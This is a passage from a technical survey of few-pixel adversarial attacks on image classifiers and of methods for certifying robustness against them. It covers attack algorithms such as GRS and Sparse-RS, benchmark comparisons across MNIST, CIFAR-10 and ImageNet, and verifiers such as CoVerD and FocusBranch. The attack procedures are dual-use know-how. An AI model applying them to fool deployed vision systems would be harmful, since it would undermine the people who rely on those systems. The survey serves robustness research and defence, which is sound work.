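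Nobody knows λ for a large network, so the paper measured the gradient's reliability directly. It stopped a search shortly before step 1,000, on images for which the search had not yet fooled the network, and tested the true effect of adding or removing each pixel. The first two numeric columns give the rank correlation between predicted and true effects. The last column gives how often the sign of the gradient picked the best of the eight corner colours, compared with 12.5% for random guessing.

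| Networks | Which pixel to add | Which pixel to remove | Best colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 0.00 | 0.14 | 23% |
| CIFAR-10, nine robust | 0.11 to 0.28 | 0.07 to 0.44 | 26–36% |
| CIFAR-10, two trained against Sparse-PGD | −0.24 and −0.17 | −0.15 and −0.14 | 13% and 11% |
| ImageNet, ordinary | −0.17 | 0.43 | 21% |
| ImageNet, four robust | 0.06 to 0.12 | 0.63 to 0.65 | 15–23% |

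On ImageNet, the gradient ranks pixels fairly well for removal but poorly for addition. On the two networks trained against Sparse-PGD, both rankings are slightly worse than random. These results cover only images that remained after hundreds of steps, and gradients may be more reliable on easier ones. On the nine robust CIFAR-10 networks, gradient-based proposals had a larger advantage over random ones before step 100 than before step 1,000.

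### The rules of Gradient-guided Random Search

GRS starts with k random pixels in random colours. Each step then works as follows:

1. For each unused pixel, predict how far the margin would fall if the pixel took its best corner colour. Draw new pixels at random, with a mild preference for high predictions.
2. For each pixel in use, predict how much it currently lowers the margin. Draw the same number of pixels to remove, with a stronger preference for those that contribute least.
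3. Set each channel of the new pixels to 1 if the gradient of the margin is negative there, and to 0 otherwise.
4. Run the network on the new picture and accept the swap only if the margin really falls.
5. After a rejection, don't propose the same pixels again until the attack has accepted another swap.

The prediction in step 1 is, for a pixel with channel values x_c and gradient g_c,

Σ max(−g_c(1 − x_c), g_c x_c), summed over the channels.

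For the two-pixel linear classifier with score 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 2 and a white picture, this gives 3 and 4, which is exactly how much blackening each pixel lowers the score.

The strength of the preference depends on a temperature T. A pixel whose prediction is z standard deviations above the average has a chance of being drawn proportional to e^(z/T). GRS uses T = 4 for adding pixels, so a pixel two standard deviations above average is 1.6 times as likely to be drawn as an average one. For removing pixels it uses T = 1, which raises that ratio to 7.4.

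Following the ranking more closely when adding pixels hurts the attack on robust ImageNet networks, because a few pixels have extreme predictions. On the three robust convolutional networks, the attack at T = 2 or below in effect chooses among only one to three of about 50,000 pixels. On two of these networks, the pixels with the highest predictions made the margin slightly worse on average. The rule against repeated proposals also helps, because it makes the search try other pixels.

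Step 4 matters most. It prevents a misleading gradient from making the current picture worse, although the gradient can still waste steps. When the attack accepted every swap instead, the share of images it failed to fool rose by 9 to 29 percentage points.

If a backward pass takes as much compute as two forward passes, 10,000 steps of GRS take as much as 30,000 forward passes, compared with up to 70,000 for the ensemble. GRS was stronger than the ensemble, or within one percentage point of it, in 17 of 18 main tests. The ensemble was clearly better in the remaining test, on a robust CIFAR-10 network, so running both attacks is still safer.

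The measurements don't fully explain why GRS works. On the two networks trained against Sparse-PGD, gradient-based proposals succeeded no more often than random ones, yet GRS matched Sparse-RS on one network and beat it on the other. GRS needs gradients, so it can't replace Sparse-RS when an attacker sees only the network's outputs.

### Attacks that also limit visibility

Su and colleagues saw changing only a few pixels as a way to hide an attack. But limiting only the number of changed pixels allows a bright red pixel in a blue sky, and Croce and Hein point out that such changes are often easy to see. The simplest remedy is to also cap the change to each value. When Modas and colleagues did this with SparseFool on 100 ImageNet images, raising the cap beyond about 25 of the 255 brightness levels hardly reduced the number of pixels needed.

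A fixed cap ignores the picture, and a change that disappears in grass may stand out in the sky. Croce and Hein therefore give every pixel its own limit. For each colour channel, they compute the standard deviation over the pixel and its left and right neighbours, then over the pixel and its neighbours above and below. They take the smaller of the two and call its square root σ. The new value must have the form

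(1 + λσ) · x, with λ between −κ and κ,

where κ sets the overall strength. All three channels of a pixel share the same λ, so the pixel gets brighter or darker but roughly keeps its colour.

Suppose a value of 0.5 has neighbours of 0.2 and 0.8 to the left and right, and 0.4 and 0.6 above and below. The smaller standard deviation is about 0.08, so σ is about 0.29. With κ = 0.5, the value can move between about 0.43 and 0.57. If the neighbours above and below were also 0.5, σ would be zero and the value couldn't change. The rule keeps the attack in textured areas and away from flat areas and straight horizontal or vertical edges, where a single altered pixel would stand out.

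Under these limits, CornerSearch tests only two versions of each pixel, the brightest and the darkest allowed. Croce and Hein also give a matching projection for PGD. The attack then has to change many more pixels. In one of their examples, an unrestricted attack changed 0.04% of the image, while the restricted one changed 2.7%. The restricted attack can also fail on images with little texture.

Heshmati, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues (2025), in *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks*, use a penalty instead of a limit. Their attack, ATOS, minimises a smooth count of altered groups together with a smooth approximation of the largest single change. A group can be one channel value, all three channels of a pixel, or a patch that overlaps its neighbours. Each group adds

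1 − exp(−s / 2σ²)

to the count, where s is the sum of squared changes in the group and σ is here a small smoothing constant. When a group is a whole pixel, changing its second and third channels adds almost nothing once the first has changed substantially, so the attack favours using a few pixels fully. ATOS needs no preset cap on the changes, but someone still has to choose how heavily to weigh visibility against the number of groups.

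## Results of few-pixel attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Results for few-pixel attacks are comparable only if the tests are similar. One pixel is 0.13% of an MNIST image, 0.1% of a CIFAR-10 image and 0.002% of an ImageNet image, and the budget may count either pixels or channel values. Targeted attacks succeed less often than untargeted ones, and some networks are much easier to fool than others. Success rates also rise if they include images that the network already mislabels, or if the attack can make more queries.

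### One pixel, three datasets

The one-pixel attack's success rate varied greatly between versions of the CIFAR-10 test set. Su and colleagues reported that it fooled three convolutional networks on an average of 68.36% of images from the Kaggle version. On the original test set, the rates were about half that or less.

| | Kaggle CIFAR-10 | Original CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks | AllConv, NiN, VGG16 | The same three, slightly modified | AlexNet |
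| Images | 500 per network | 500 per network | 150 |
| Mislabelled images | Included | Excluded | Not stated |
| Searches per image | Nine, one per wrong label | One, for any wrong label | One, for any wrong label |
| Success rate | 68.71%, 72.85%, 63.53% | 22.60%, 35.20%, 31.40% | 16.04% |

Differences in the test images probably explain most of the gap between the two CIFAR-10 results. Kaggle's test set has 300,000 images, some of them rotated, clipped, blurred or containing bad pixels. Networks tend to be less confident on such images, so a smaller change can flip the label. The Kaggle test also included images that the networks misclassified. Su and colleagues seem to have used the network's own prediction as the true label in that test, so these images did not automatically count as successful attacks, but many were probably close to a decision boundary.

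On the original test set, Su and colleagues also tried nine targeted searches per image, with success rates of 22.67%, 32.00% and 30.33%, close to those for a single untargeted search. Random changes to single pixels fooled AllConv on 49.70% of the Kaggle images and VGG16 on 15.57%, which suggests that the networks were already easy to fool on many of these images.

The ImageNet result is the least certain. With 150 images, the margin of error is about six percentage points, and 16.04% of 150 isn't a whole number. The search also used the same number of candidates as on CIFAR-10, although the images had 50 times as many pixels, so a longer search might have succeeded on more of them.

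Su and colleagues also tested larger pixel budgets on the Kaggle images. Changing three pixels fooled a network on 86.53% of images, and changing five fooled one on 86.34%. On the same network and images, an attacker with five pixels can do everything that an attacker with three can, so the extra pixels can't explain the lower rate. The caption of the results table lists different networks for the two tests, but the text lists AllConv for both.

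### Early tests of adversarial training

In 2019, Croce and Hein's CornerSearch attack fooled ordinary networks by changing a median of seven pixels on MNIST and two on CIFAR-10, while SparseFool changed 12 on both. On a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, CornerSearch changed a median of 50 pixels and SparseFool 101, but CornerSearch took 953 seconds per image and SparseFool took 17.

They then tested whether adversarial training helps. The table shows robust accuracy on 500 images when an attack can change up to 15 pixels on MNIST (1.9% of the image) and 10 on CIFAR-10 (1%).

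| Dataset | Training | Clean accuracy | SparseFool | PGD₀ | CornerSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 99.2% | 41.2% | 3.6% | 9.2% |
| | ℓ∞ | 98.5% | 96.0% | 60.0% | 0.0% |
| | ℓ2 | 99.0% | 85.0% | 34.0% | 55.4% |
| | PGD₀, 20 pixels | 96.4% | 63.6% | 74.6% | 39.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 88.4% | 57.0% | 7.0% | 2.2% |
| | ℓ∞ | 79.9% | 57.6% | 22.6% | 10.8% |
| | ℓ2 | 80.4% | 60.6% | 25.4% | 13.8% |
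| | PGD₀, 20 pixels | 82.3% | 63.8% | 54.8% | 46.0% |

CornerSearch fooled the ℓ∞-trained MNIST network on every image, although SparseFool rarely fooled it. Each attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, so the lowest figure in each row is the best estimate. By this estimate, ℓ∞ training gave no protection on MNIST, where robust accuracy was 3.6% for the ordinary network and 0% for the ℓ∞-trained one.

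The likely cause is gradient masking. The network, from Mądry and colleagues, is probably insensitive to background brightness of up to 0.3. If so, brightening a black pixel slightly barely changes the scores, and an attack that follows the gradient is unlikely to choose that pixel. CornerSearch doesn't use gradients and tries turning the pixel white.

Training against PGD₀ helped much more. On CIFAR-10, the network had 46.0% robust accuracy and lost about six points of clean accuracy, less than the 8.5 points lost with ℓ∞ training. But testing with PGD₀ overestimated the robustness of networks trained against it. On MNIST, robust accuracy was 74.6% under PGD₀ but 39.8% under CornerSearch, so a defence needs to be tested with attacks not used in its training.

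### MNIST: newer attacks on robust networks

Cinà and colleagues included two adversarially trained MNIST networks, one trained with DDN and one with TRADES, in their comparison of σ-zero with 11 other attacks. They counted changed channel values, which are the same as changed pixels in greyscale images. The table gives the median number of changed pixels and the share of test images on which each attack fooled the network by changing at most 24 pixels (3% of the image). The last two attacks in the table work with a fixed budget, so they have no median.

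| Attack | DDN network, median | DDN network, fooled | TRADES network, median | TRADES network, fooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SparseFool | 469 | 6.7% | 463 | 1.0% |
| FMN | 29 | 35.9% | 24 | 50.7% |
| BB | 18 | 71.2% | 18 | 56.5% |
| σ-zero | 16 | 83.8% | 9 | 98.0% |
| Sparse-PGD, better version | – | 82.8% | – | 67.9% |
| Sparse-RS | – | 79.5% | – | 98.9% |

The TRADES network appears more robust than the other network under Sparse-PGD but is much less robust under Sparse-RS and σ-zero. Misleading gradients can't fully explain this, because σ-zero also relies on gradients and still fooled the TRADES network on 98% of images.

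SparseFool's medians of more than 460 pixels are far above the 12 it needed on Croce and Hein's ordinary network, so the median on one MNIST network can be a very poor guide to the median on another.

The number of queries can matter just as much. With 2,000 queries per image, FMN eventually fooled the TRADES network on 99.4% of images. With 200, it succeeded on only 14.8%, however many pixels it changed.

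### CIFAR-10: the unit changes which attack looks best

On CIFAR-10, σ-zero had to change a median of five channel values to fool an ordinary WideResNet-28-10, and a median of between 10 and 32 for each of nine robust networks. The two networks trained against ℓ1 changes had the highest medians, 20 and 32. An image has 3,072 channel values, so 32 is about 1% of them.

Cinà and colleagues report that σ-zero beat the fixed-budget attacks in 17 of 18 comparisons, but the margins depend on the budget. With a budget of 24 values, their tables show another attack ahead on five of the 12 MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, each time by less than one percentage point.

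More queries can also reverse the ranking of two attacks. With up to 2,000 queries each, σ-zero fooled one ℓ∞-trained network on 77.1% of images by changing at most 24 values, and Sparse-RS did so on 72.5%. With up to 10,000 queries, Sparse-RS reached 82.9% and σ-zero 80.9%. Sparse-RS uses random search, which improves slowly, so a test with few queries can underestimate it.

σ-zero was much weaker than the sparse-AutoAttack ensemble when the budget counted pixels instead of channel values. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* tested σ-zero on an ordinary network with a budget of five pixels, and 26.7% of images survived, compared with 5.7% for the ensemble. On nine robust networks with a budget of 20 pixels, between 19% and 37% survived σ-zero, compared with 5% to 14% for the ensemble. σ-zero isn't designed to keep its changes in the same pixels, so its good results in channel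 values are weak evidence of how it compares with other attacks under a pixel budget.

The next table gives robust accuracy under sparse-AutoAttack for different pixel budgets, with Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS) in the last column. The tests used 1,000 or 2,000 images, and a dash means no test at that budget. The two networks in the bottom rows were trained against Sparse-PGD with a budget of 120 pixels.

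| Training | 5 pixels | 10 pixels | 20 pixels | 30 pixels | GRS, 20 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.7% | 0.1% | – | – | – |
| ℓ∞ | 44.3% | 23.6% | 6.3% | 0.7% | 4.6% |
| ℓ2 | 59.7% | 31.3% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 6.4% |
| Sparse-PGD | 72.9% | 59.2% | 35.2% | 19.5% | 34.8% |
| Sparse-PGD with TRADES | – | – | 61.3% | – | 58.0% |

Dense adversarial training, which lets the attacker change every pixel slightly, helps against attacks limited to very few pixels. With five pixels, the ordinary network misclassifies nearly every image, while the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 networks still classify about half correctly. The advantage is nearly gone at 20 pixels (2% of the image), where all nine densely trained networks had between 3% and 12% accuracy under GRS.

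Training against few-pixel attacks also helps at larger pixel budgets, but testing with the training attack overstates the benefit. The network trained against Sparse-PGD kept 72.0% robust accuracy at 30 pixels under the better version of that attack. Sparse-RS reduced this to 19.5%, even though the network had trained against attacks on four times as many pixels. Testing with PGD₀ likewise overstated the robustness of Croce and Hein's networks.

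Even these lower figures are probably too high. Combining the results of GRS and the ensemble lowers the figure for the TRADES version to 56.3%, and a longer run of an earlier version of GRS lowered it to 55.3% on its own. Across all 13 CIFAR-10 tests, GRS fooled the networks on 455 images that the ensemble missed, and the ensemble fooled them on 263 that GRS missed. Since each of these strong attacks missed images that the other found, a third could well find more.

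GRS is also faster, taking 138 to 166 seconds per 1,000 images, compared with 527 to 699 seconds for the three attacks in the ensemble. But these times assume every attack runs on every image, which the ensemble normally avoids, so the practical difference is smaller.

### ImageNet: small budgets and many initial mistakes

The same study tested five ImageNet networks on 1,000 images each. The table gives robust accuracy under GRS for three of them, with the sparse-AutoAttack result in brackets. Wong and colleagues trained the robust ResNet-50 with single-step attacks.

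| Network | 20 pixels | 50 pixels | 100 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 17.2% (17.6%) | 3.3% (2.6%) | 0.9% (0.3%) |
| ResNet-50, ℓ∞ | 16.9% (16.9%) | 6.7% (7.6%) | 3.4% (4.6%) |
| XCiT-S12, ℓ∞ | 44.6% (46.1%) | 26.4% (28.4%) | 14.5% (14.7%) |

Fifty pixels are about 0.1% of an ImageNet image, the same share as one pixel of a CIFAR-10 image. Yet changing up to 50 pixels fooled the ordinary ResNet-50 on nearly every image, while changing one pixel fooled Su and colleagues' networks on at most about 35% of the original CIFAR-10 test images. The networks and attacks differ, but part of the reason is that an attacker with 50 pixels can combine their effects and choose among far more arrangements.

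At 20 pixels, the two ResNet-50 networks have about the same robust accuracy. This measure counts all images, including those misclassified without an attack, and the robust network's clean accuracy is about 56%, compared with about 76% for the ordinary one. Among the images each network classifies correctly without an attack, roughly 30% stay correct under attack for the robust network and 23% for the ordinary one. At 50 pixels, the shares are about 12% and 4%. For XCiT-S12, they are about 62% at 20 pixels and 37% at 50, so the choice of network makes more difference here than ℓ∞ training does for the ResNet-50.

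Images that are misclassified before any attack distort medians even more. Cinà and colleagues give these images a distance of 0 and include them in the median. Under σ-zero, the median is five channel values for an ordinary ResNet-18 and three for an ℓ∞-trained network. However, the ℓ∞-trained network's clean accuracy is only 62.6%, so its overall median is only about the 20th percentile of the distances for images it classifies correctly. At a budget of 100 values, the ranking reverses, and σ-zero succeeds on 99.7% of images for the ordinary network and 94.7% for the ℓ∞-trained one.

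Two other robust ImageNet networks have a median of 0, which means that each misclassified at least half of the images before any attack. Their listed clean accuracies are 55.6% and 64.0%, so the 1,000 test images may have been unusually hard for them, or the list may contain an error.

### Attack ensembles and defence rankings

Scionis and colleagues built ℓ0 attack ensembles for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, where the ℓ0 distance also counts changed channel values. With 12,000 queries per image, the ensemble scored between 98.1% and 99.8% of the best result from the whole attack pool on the 13 held-out networks. σ-zero used 8,500 of those queries, mostly for random restarts and targeted runs.

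These scores compare the ensemble only with its own pool, which has no gradient-free attack such as Sparse-RS. The lowest score, 98.1%, is for the network trained against Sparse-PGD with TRADES. In the pixel tests, this network had 85.8% robust accuracy under σ-zero and 58.0% under GRS. The pool's distances for this network could therefore be far too long.

The same ensembles also rank 20 CIFAR-10 defences by mean distance. The table gives the ranks of five defences in each norm.

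| Defence | Trained against | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C16 | 120 pixels, with TRADES | 1 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| C15 | 120 pixels, with PGD | 4 | 19 | 19 | 19 |
| C9 | ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | 2 | 3 | 7 | 15 |
| C8 | ℓ1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 16 |
| C6 | ℓ∞ | 13 | 14 | 16 | 1 |

Training against few-pixel attacks gave almost no protection against dense ones. C15 and C16 both have 0% robust accuracy at the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Training against ℓ1 changes is a better compromise, since C8 does well in three of the four norms.

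C16's ℓ0 lead is probably exaggerated, because the attacks in the pool do badly on it. It may still be the most robust of these defences against few-pixel attacks, since it also kept the highest robust accuracy of all the CIFAR-10 networks that GRS attacked with 20 pixels. C15's fourth place is less certain, because the attacks in the pool also do badly on C15 and it is only a few points ahead of C11 in fifth place.

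### Why MNIST and CIFAR-10 give different rankings

PGD₀ was the strongest attack on Croce and Hein's ordinary MNIST network at budgets of four pixels or more, while CornerSearch was stronger on CIFAR-10. One likely reason is that CornerSearch first tests each pixel alone. This works well on CIFAR-10, where changing one or two pixels is often enough, but an MNIST attack typically needs about seven, and the seven pixels that do the most damage separately may not do the most damage together. PGD₀ updates its pixels together, so it can account for some of these combined effects.

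The ranking of defences also differs between datasets. ℓ∞ training was useless against few-pixel attacks on MNIST but gave some protection on CIFAR-10. An MNIST network can resist ℓ∞ changes by ignoring faint marks on the black background, but this does not protect it against a fully white pixel. Photographs have no such background, so a CIFAR-10 network probably has to become less sensitive to changes in general, which also weakens the effect of large changes to a few pixels.

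MNIST is therefore useful for checking whether an attack works despite misleading gradients, and its small images make exhaustive tests easier. It can't show how an attack chooses colours, and its defence rankings may not hold for photographs. CIFAR-10 has the widest range of defences, including those trained against few-pixel attacks, so it is the best of the three for comparing training methods. But its images are so small that 20 pixels cover 2% of each one.

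ImageNet is the best test of whether a search can handle images with a realistic number of pixels. The ImageNet results show little about which kind of adversarial training works best against few-pixel attacks, because all ten ImageNet defences that Scionis and colleagues ranked were trained against ℓ∞ changes, as were the four robust networks in the GRS tests.

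## Proving that no few-pixel attack succeeds

When a few-pixel attack fails, a better attack might still succeed. Ruling this out requires a proof for every set of k pixels the attacker could change. For each set, the allowed images form a box, because the chosen pixels can take any value from 0 to 1 and the others stay fixed. An ordinary ℓ∞ verifier can check that box.

Checking every set of pixels is difficult because there are so many. An MNIST image has 1.6 × 10¹⁰ sets of four pixels and 3.2 × 10¹⁴ sets of six. At 16 milliseconds per check, typical for a fast verifier on a small network, checking the sets of four alone would take about eight years.

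### Covering many sets with one proof

If no change to a particular set of 34 pixels alters the label a network gives an image, then no change to any four of those pixels does either. One proof about the 34 pixels therefore covers all 46,376 sets of four among them.

A covering design is a collection of larger sets, called blocks, such that every set of k pixels lies inside at least one block. For example, the pixels 1, 3, 7 and 8 form six pairs, and three blocks contain them all:

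- {1, 3, 7} contains {1, 3}, {1, 7} and {3, 7}.
- {1, 3, 8} contains {1, 3}, {1, 8} and {3, 8}.
- {3, 7, 8} contains {3, 7}, {3, 8} and {7, 8}.

With a budget of two pixels, three proofs are enough instead of six. A single block of all four pixels would need only one proof, but a harder one, because it must cover changes to all four at once. The best block size balances the number of proofs against the chance that each one succeeds.

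### Calzone and CoVerD

Calzone, a verifier from 2023, combines covering designs with a fast but incomplete ℓ∞ verifier. Shapira, Wiesel and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs*, describe its steps:

1. Cover all sets of k pixels in the image with blocks of equal size, at most 99 pixels each.
2. Run the fast verifier on each block, allowing every pixel in the block to change.
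3. If a proof fails, replace the block with smaller blocks that cover all its sets of k pixels, and try those.
4. If a block has only k pixels left and the proof still fails, run an exact mixed-integer solver, which either proves the block safe or finds an adversarial example.

The image is safe once no blocks remain. To choose the block sizes, Calzone first tests 400 random sets of each size to estimate how often the proof succeeds and how long it takes.

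For a budget of four pixels on MNIST, Calzone's first covering has on average four times as many blocks as the best known theoretical minimum. For five pixels, it has more than eight times as many. Finite geometry provides much smaller coverings, but only for certain numbers of points, and 784, the number of pixels in an MNIST image, isn't one of them.

Shapira and colleagues' verifier, CoVerD, starts from a geometric covering of a larger set of points and deletes the points it doesn't need. For example, every pair of seven points appears in one of the blocks {1,2,4}, {2,3,5}, {3,4,6}, {4,5,7}, {1,5,6}, {2,6,7} and {1,3,7}. For an image with four pixels, CoVerD could delete points 5, 6 and 7. This leaves {1,2,4}, {1,3}, {2,3} and {3,4}, plus three single-pixel blocks that need no check because they contain no pair. The remaining blocks still contain every pair of the four pixels, but they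 vary in size.

There are many such coverings to choose from, and building them all would take too much time and memory. CoVerD instead uses formulas for the mean and variance of the block sizes to predict how many blocks of each size a covering will have. It then estimates the total time as

Σ N_s · (t_s + f_s · r_s), summed over the block sizes s,

where N_s is the number of blocks of size s, t_s the time to check one, f_s the share of checks that fail and r_s the time to deal with a failed block.

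On one MNIST image with a budget of four pixels, CoVerD compared 50 coverings, including these two:

| Blocks | Mean block size | Proofs that succeed at about that size | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 292,561 | 34.1 pixels | 94% | 21.2 minutes |
| 137,561 | 41.3 pixels | 66% | 27.9 minutes |

The covering with more blocks is faster because fewer of its proofs fail. CoVerD chose it and proved the image safe in 23.5 minutes on eight graphics processors. It ran the fast verifier 659,326 times, or about once for every 24,000 sets of four pixels, and did not use the exact solver.

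On safe images, CoVerD was on average 2.8 times as fast as Calzone with a budget of four pixels and 5.1 times as fast with five. It also proved some images safe against changes to six pixels, which the Calzone study hadn't attempted.

### Counting only the k most harmful pixels

CoVerD's proofs allow every pixel in a block to change, although the attacker can change only k of them. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks*, account for this limit. Verifiers of this kind bound the network with linear functions, and the minimum of a linear function is easy to find when only k pixels can change. The verifier calculates the most that each pixel could lower the function, adding up the channels of a colour pixel, and subtracts the k largest amounts from the function's value on the original image.

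In the two-pixel classifier from the first section, the white picture scores 5. Blackening one pixel lowers the score by 3, and blackening the other lowers it by 4. A proof that allows both pixels to change fails, because the score can then fall to −2. If only one pixel can change, the score cannot fall below 1, which proves the picture safe from one-pixel attacks.

This bound alone is usually too loose for a neural network. The table gives results for a one-pixel budget on the first 100 test images. The exact numbers of safe images come from Calzone.

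| Dataset and network | Correctly classified | Safe against any one-pixel change | Proved by the bound alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 99 | 97 | 94 |
| MNIST, small convolutional | 98 | 95 | 36 |
| MNIST, large convolutional | 97 | 94 | 0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, medium convolutional | 86 | 83 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | 70 | 61 | 0 |

The bound works much better within blocks, where fewer pixels can change. Adding it to CoVerD made the hardest proofs about three times as fast on average. This combination was the strongest method before FocusBranch.

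### FocusBranch: a focus set with a level

In CoVerD, each proof covers attacks that stay entirely inside one block. *FocusBranch* also allows proofs about attacks that are only partly inside a set. Each of its subproblems has a focus set of pixels and a level l. The subproblem covers attacks that change at most k − l pixels outside the focus set, where k is the total number of pixels an attack may change. A covered attack that changes k pixels must therefore change at least l inside the focus set.

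Suppose an image has eight pixels, the budget is four, the focus set is {1, 3, 7, 8} and the level is 2. The subproblem covers an attack on pixels 1, 3, 5 and 6, because only two of them, 5 and 6, are outside the focus set. It doesn't cover an attack on pixels 2, 4, 5 and 7, because three of them, 2, 4 and 5, are outside the set.

To bound a subproblem, FocusBranch takes the l pixels in the focus set with the largest possible effect, then the k − l pixels with the largest effect among all the others. Suppose the eight pixels could lower a linear bound on the margin by these amounts:

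| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest effect | 3 | 9 | 1 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 1 |

Without the focus set, the worst four pixels are 2, 4, 5 and 6, with a total effect of 28. When two of the four must come from the focus set, the worst choice is 1, 7, 2 and 4, with a total of 22. If the bound starts at 25, the proof fails for all attacks together but succeeds for this subproblem.

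When a proof fails, FocusBranch splits the subproblem in one of two ways:

- If the focus set has more pixels than the level, a covering design divides it. At level 2, {1, 3, 7, 8} becomes {1, 3, 7}, {1, 3, 8} and {3, 7, 8}, all still at level 2.
- If the focus set has exactly as many pixels as the level, FocusBranch adds one pixel and raises the level by one. At level 2, {1, 3} becomes six subproblems at level 3, one for each other pixel in the image.

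Once the focus set and the level have both reached k pixels, FocusBranch cannot split the case further, so it uses an exact solver to settle it. Only 7.4% of the images that FocusBranch proved safe needed the solver.

Proofs at low levels can save much work. On MNIST with a budget of five pixels, a proof for the focus set {1, 3} at level 2 covers all 79 million five-pixel sets that contain pixels 1 and 3. For each image, FocusBranch tests a sample of subproblems and starts at the level with the lowest estimated time. If it always started at level k, it would have the same subproblems as CoVerD with the tighter bound.

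### What FocusBranch proved

The study tested 13 networks: ten for MNIST, two for Fashion-MNIST and one for CIFAR-10. It used 100 images per network, except for the CIFAR-10 network and the largest MNIST network, which had ten each. The percentages below are shares of candidate instances, meaning images that the network classifies correctly and that have no known adversarial example within the budget. Most runs had a 30-minute limit per image on four GPUs.

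These are the results with a budget of five pixels, leaving out the two networks tested on only ten images:

| Networks | Correctly classified | Candidate instances | Proved by FocusBranch | Proved by CoVerD with the tighter bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six fully connected | 598 | 421 | 367 (87.2%) | 179 (42.5%) |
| Five convolutional | 460 | 319 | 274 (85.9%) | 196 (61.4%) |

The success rates are high partly because they exclude images with known adversarial examples. Counting all 1,100 images gives lower and upper bounds on average robust accuracy. The share of images proved safe is the lower bound, and the share that are candidates is the upper bound, because every other image is either misclassified already or has a known adversarial example.

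| Pixel budget | Proved safe | Not known to fail |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 85.5% | 85.5% |
| 4 | 76.3% | 77.2% |
| 5 | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| 6 | 33.4% | 58.7% |

At three pixels, the upper and lower bounds on robust accuracy are equal for all 11 networks, so no stronger attack could lower that accuracy on these images. It is 84% to 94% on the MNIST networks, and 66% and 68% on the two Fashion-MNIST networks. At six pixels, the proofs leave a quarter of the images undecided.

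The comparison with CoVerD also depends on hardware, because FocusBranch can process many subproblems at once on a graphics processor and CoVerD cannot. In tests on one processor without parallel work, mostly at budgets of five and six pixels, FocusBranch still proved 292 images robust on fully connected networks, compared with 197 for CoVerD. On convolutional networks it proved 140, compared with 155 for CoVerD, so its advantage there comes mainly from parallel processing. The linear bounds in a convolutional network often depend on only a few pixels. An attacker who can freely choose even one pixel outside the focus set can pick one of these, so proofs at lower levels rarely succeed.

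Five of the six fully connected networks had been trained with provable bounds against few-pixel changes, which generally makes networks easier to verify. On the sixth, which had not, FocusBranch proved for 69% of the candidates that no five-pixel attack succeeds.

### CIFAR-10 and larger networks

There is much less evidence for CIFAR-10. FocusBranch tested one small convolutional network on ten images, with a budget of three pixels. The network classified nine images correctly, and four of those had known adversarial examples. FocusBranch proved four of the remaining five safe and ran out of time on the fifth. Ten images are too few for a useful estimate of robust accuracy.

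Colour makes the linear bounds looser, because an attacker can change three values in each pixel. In the experiments of Shapira and colleagues, proving a CIFAR-10 image safe against three-pixel attacks took an average of 5.8 million runs of the fast verifier and 1,934 runs of the exact solver. On a small convolutional MNIST network, it took an average of about 10,000 runs of the fast verifier and almost none of the exact solver.

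Larger networks also have looser bounds. FocusBranch took 13 minutes per proof for only three pixels on the largest network tested, an MNIST network with 34,688 neurons. A proof for an ImageNet image must also cover about a billion times as many sets of five pixels as one for an MNIST image. The few-pixel results for WideResNets and ImageNet networks in the previous section therefore remain upper bounds on robust accuracy.

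Software errors affect few-pixel proofs too. *FocusBranch* reports that auto_LiRPA, a widely used verification library, declared some images safe even though they had known adversarial examples. The library's few-pixel code assumes that inputs lie between 0 and 1, but some of the networks use a different scale.

### Randomised ablation

Randomised ablation avoids the search over pixel sets by changing the classifier. In *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, Levine and Feizi (2019) keep a small random selection of pixels, hide the rest and classify the result with a network. They train the network on such images, using a code for hidden pixels that differs from every colour. The classifier's output is the most common label over 10,000 random selections.

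An attack on a few pixels can affect only the votes in which at least one altered pixel is visible. If the image has d pixels, the selection keeps e of them and the attacker changes k, the share of such selections is

Δ = 1 − C(d − k, e) / C(d, e),

where C(n, e) is the number of ways to choose e pixels from n. No label's share of the vote can change by more than Δ, so a label that wins by more than ½ + Δ is safe.

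For MNIST with 45 of 784 pixels visible, Δ is about 0.38 for eight altered pixels, so the winning label needs about 88% of the votes for the prediction to be guaranteed. At 12 altered pixels, Δ exceeds ½ and even a unanimous vote gives no guarantee. Keeping fewer pixels visible lowers Δ but makes the picture harder to recognise.

| Dataset | Visible pixels | Median certified pixels | Clean accuracy | Ordinary network |
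|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 45 of 784 | 8 | 96.7% | 99.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 75 of 1,024 | 7 | 78.3% | 93.0% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 of 50,176 | 16 | 61.0% | 76.2% |

Misclassified images are included in the median as failures, so at least half of all test images have a guarantee against changes to that many pixels. Clean accuracy drops by about two percentage points on MNIST but about 15 on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Each prediction also takes 10,000 runs of the network.

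These numbers aren't comparable with FocusBranch's. As with other smoothing methods, each guarantee is probabilistic, here with 95% confidence, and covers only the vote, not an ordinary network.

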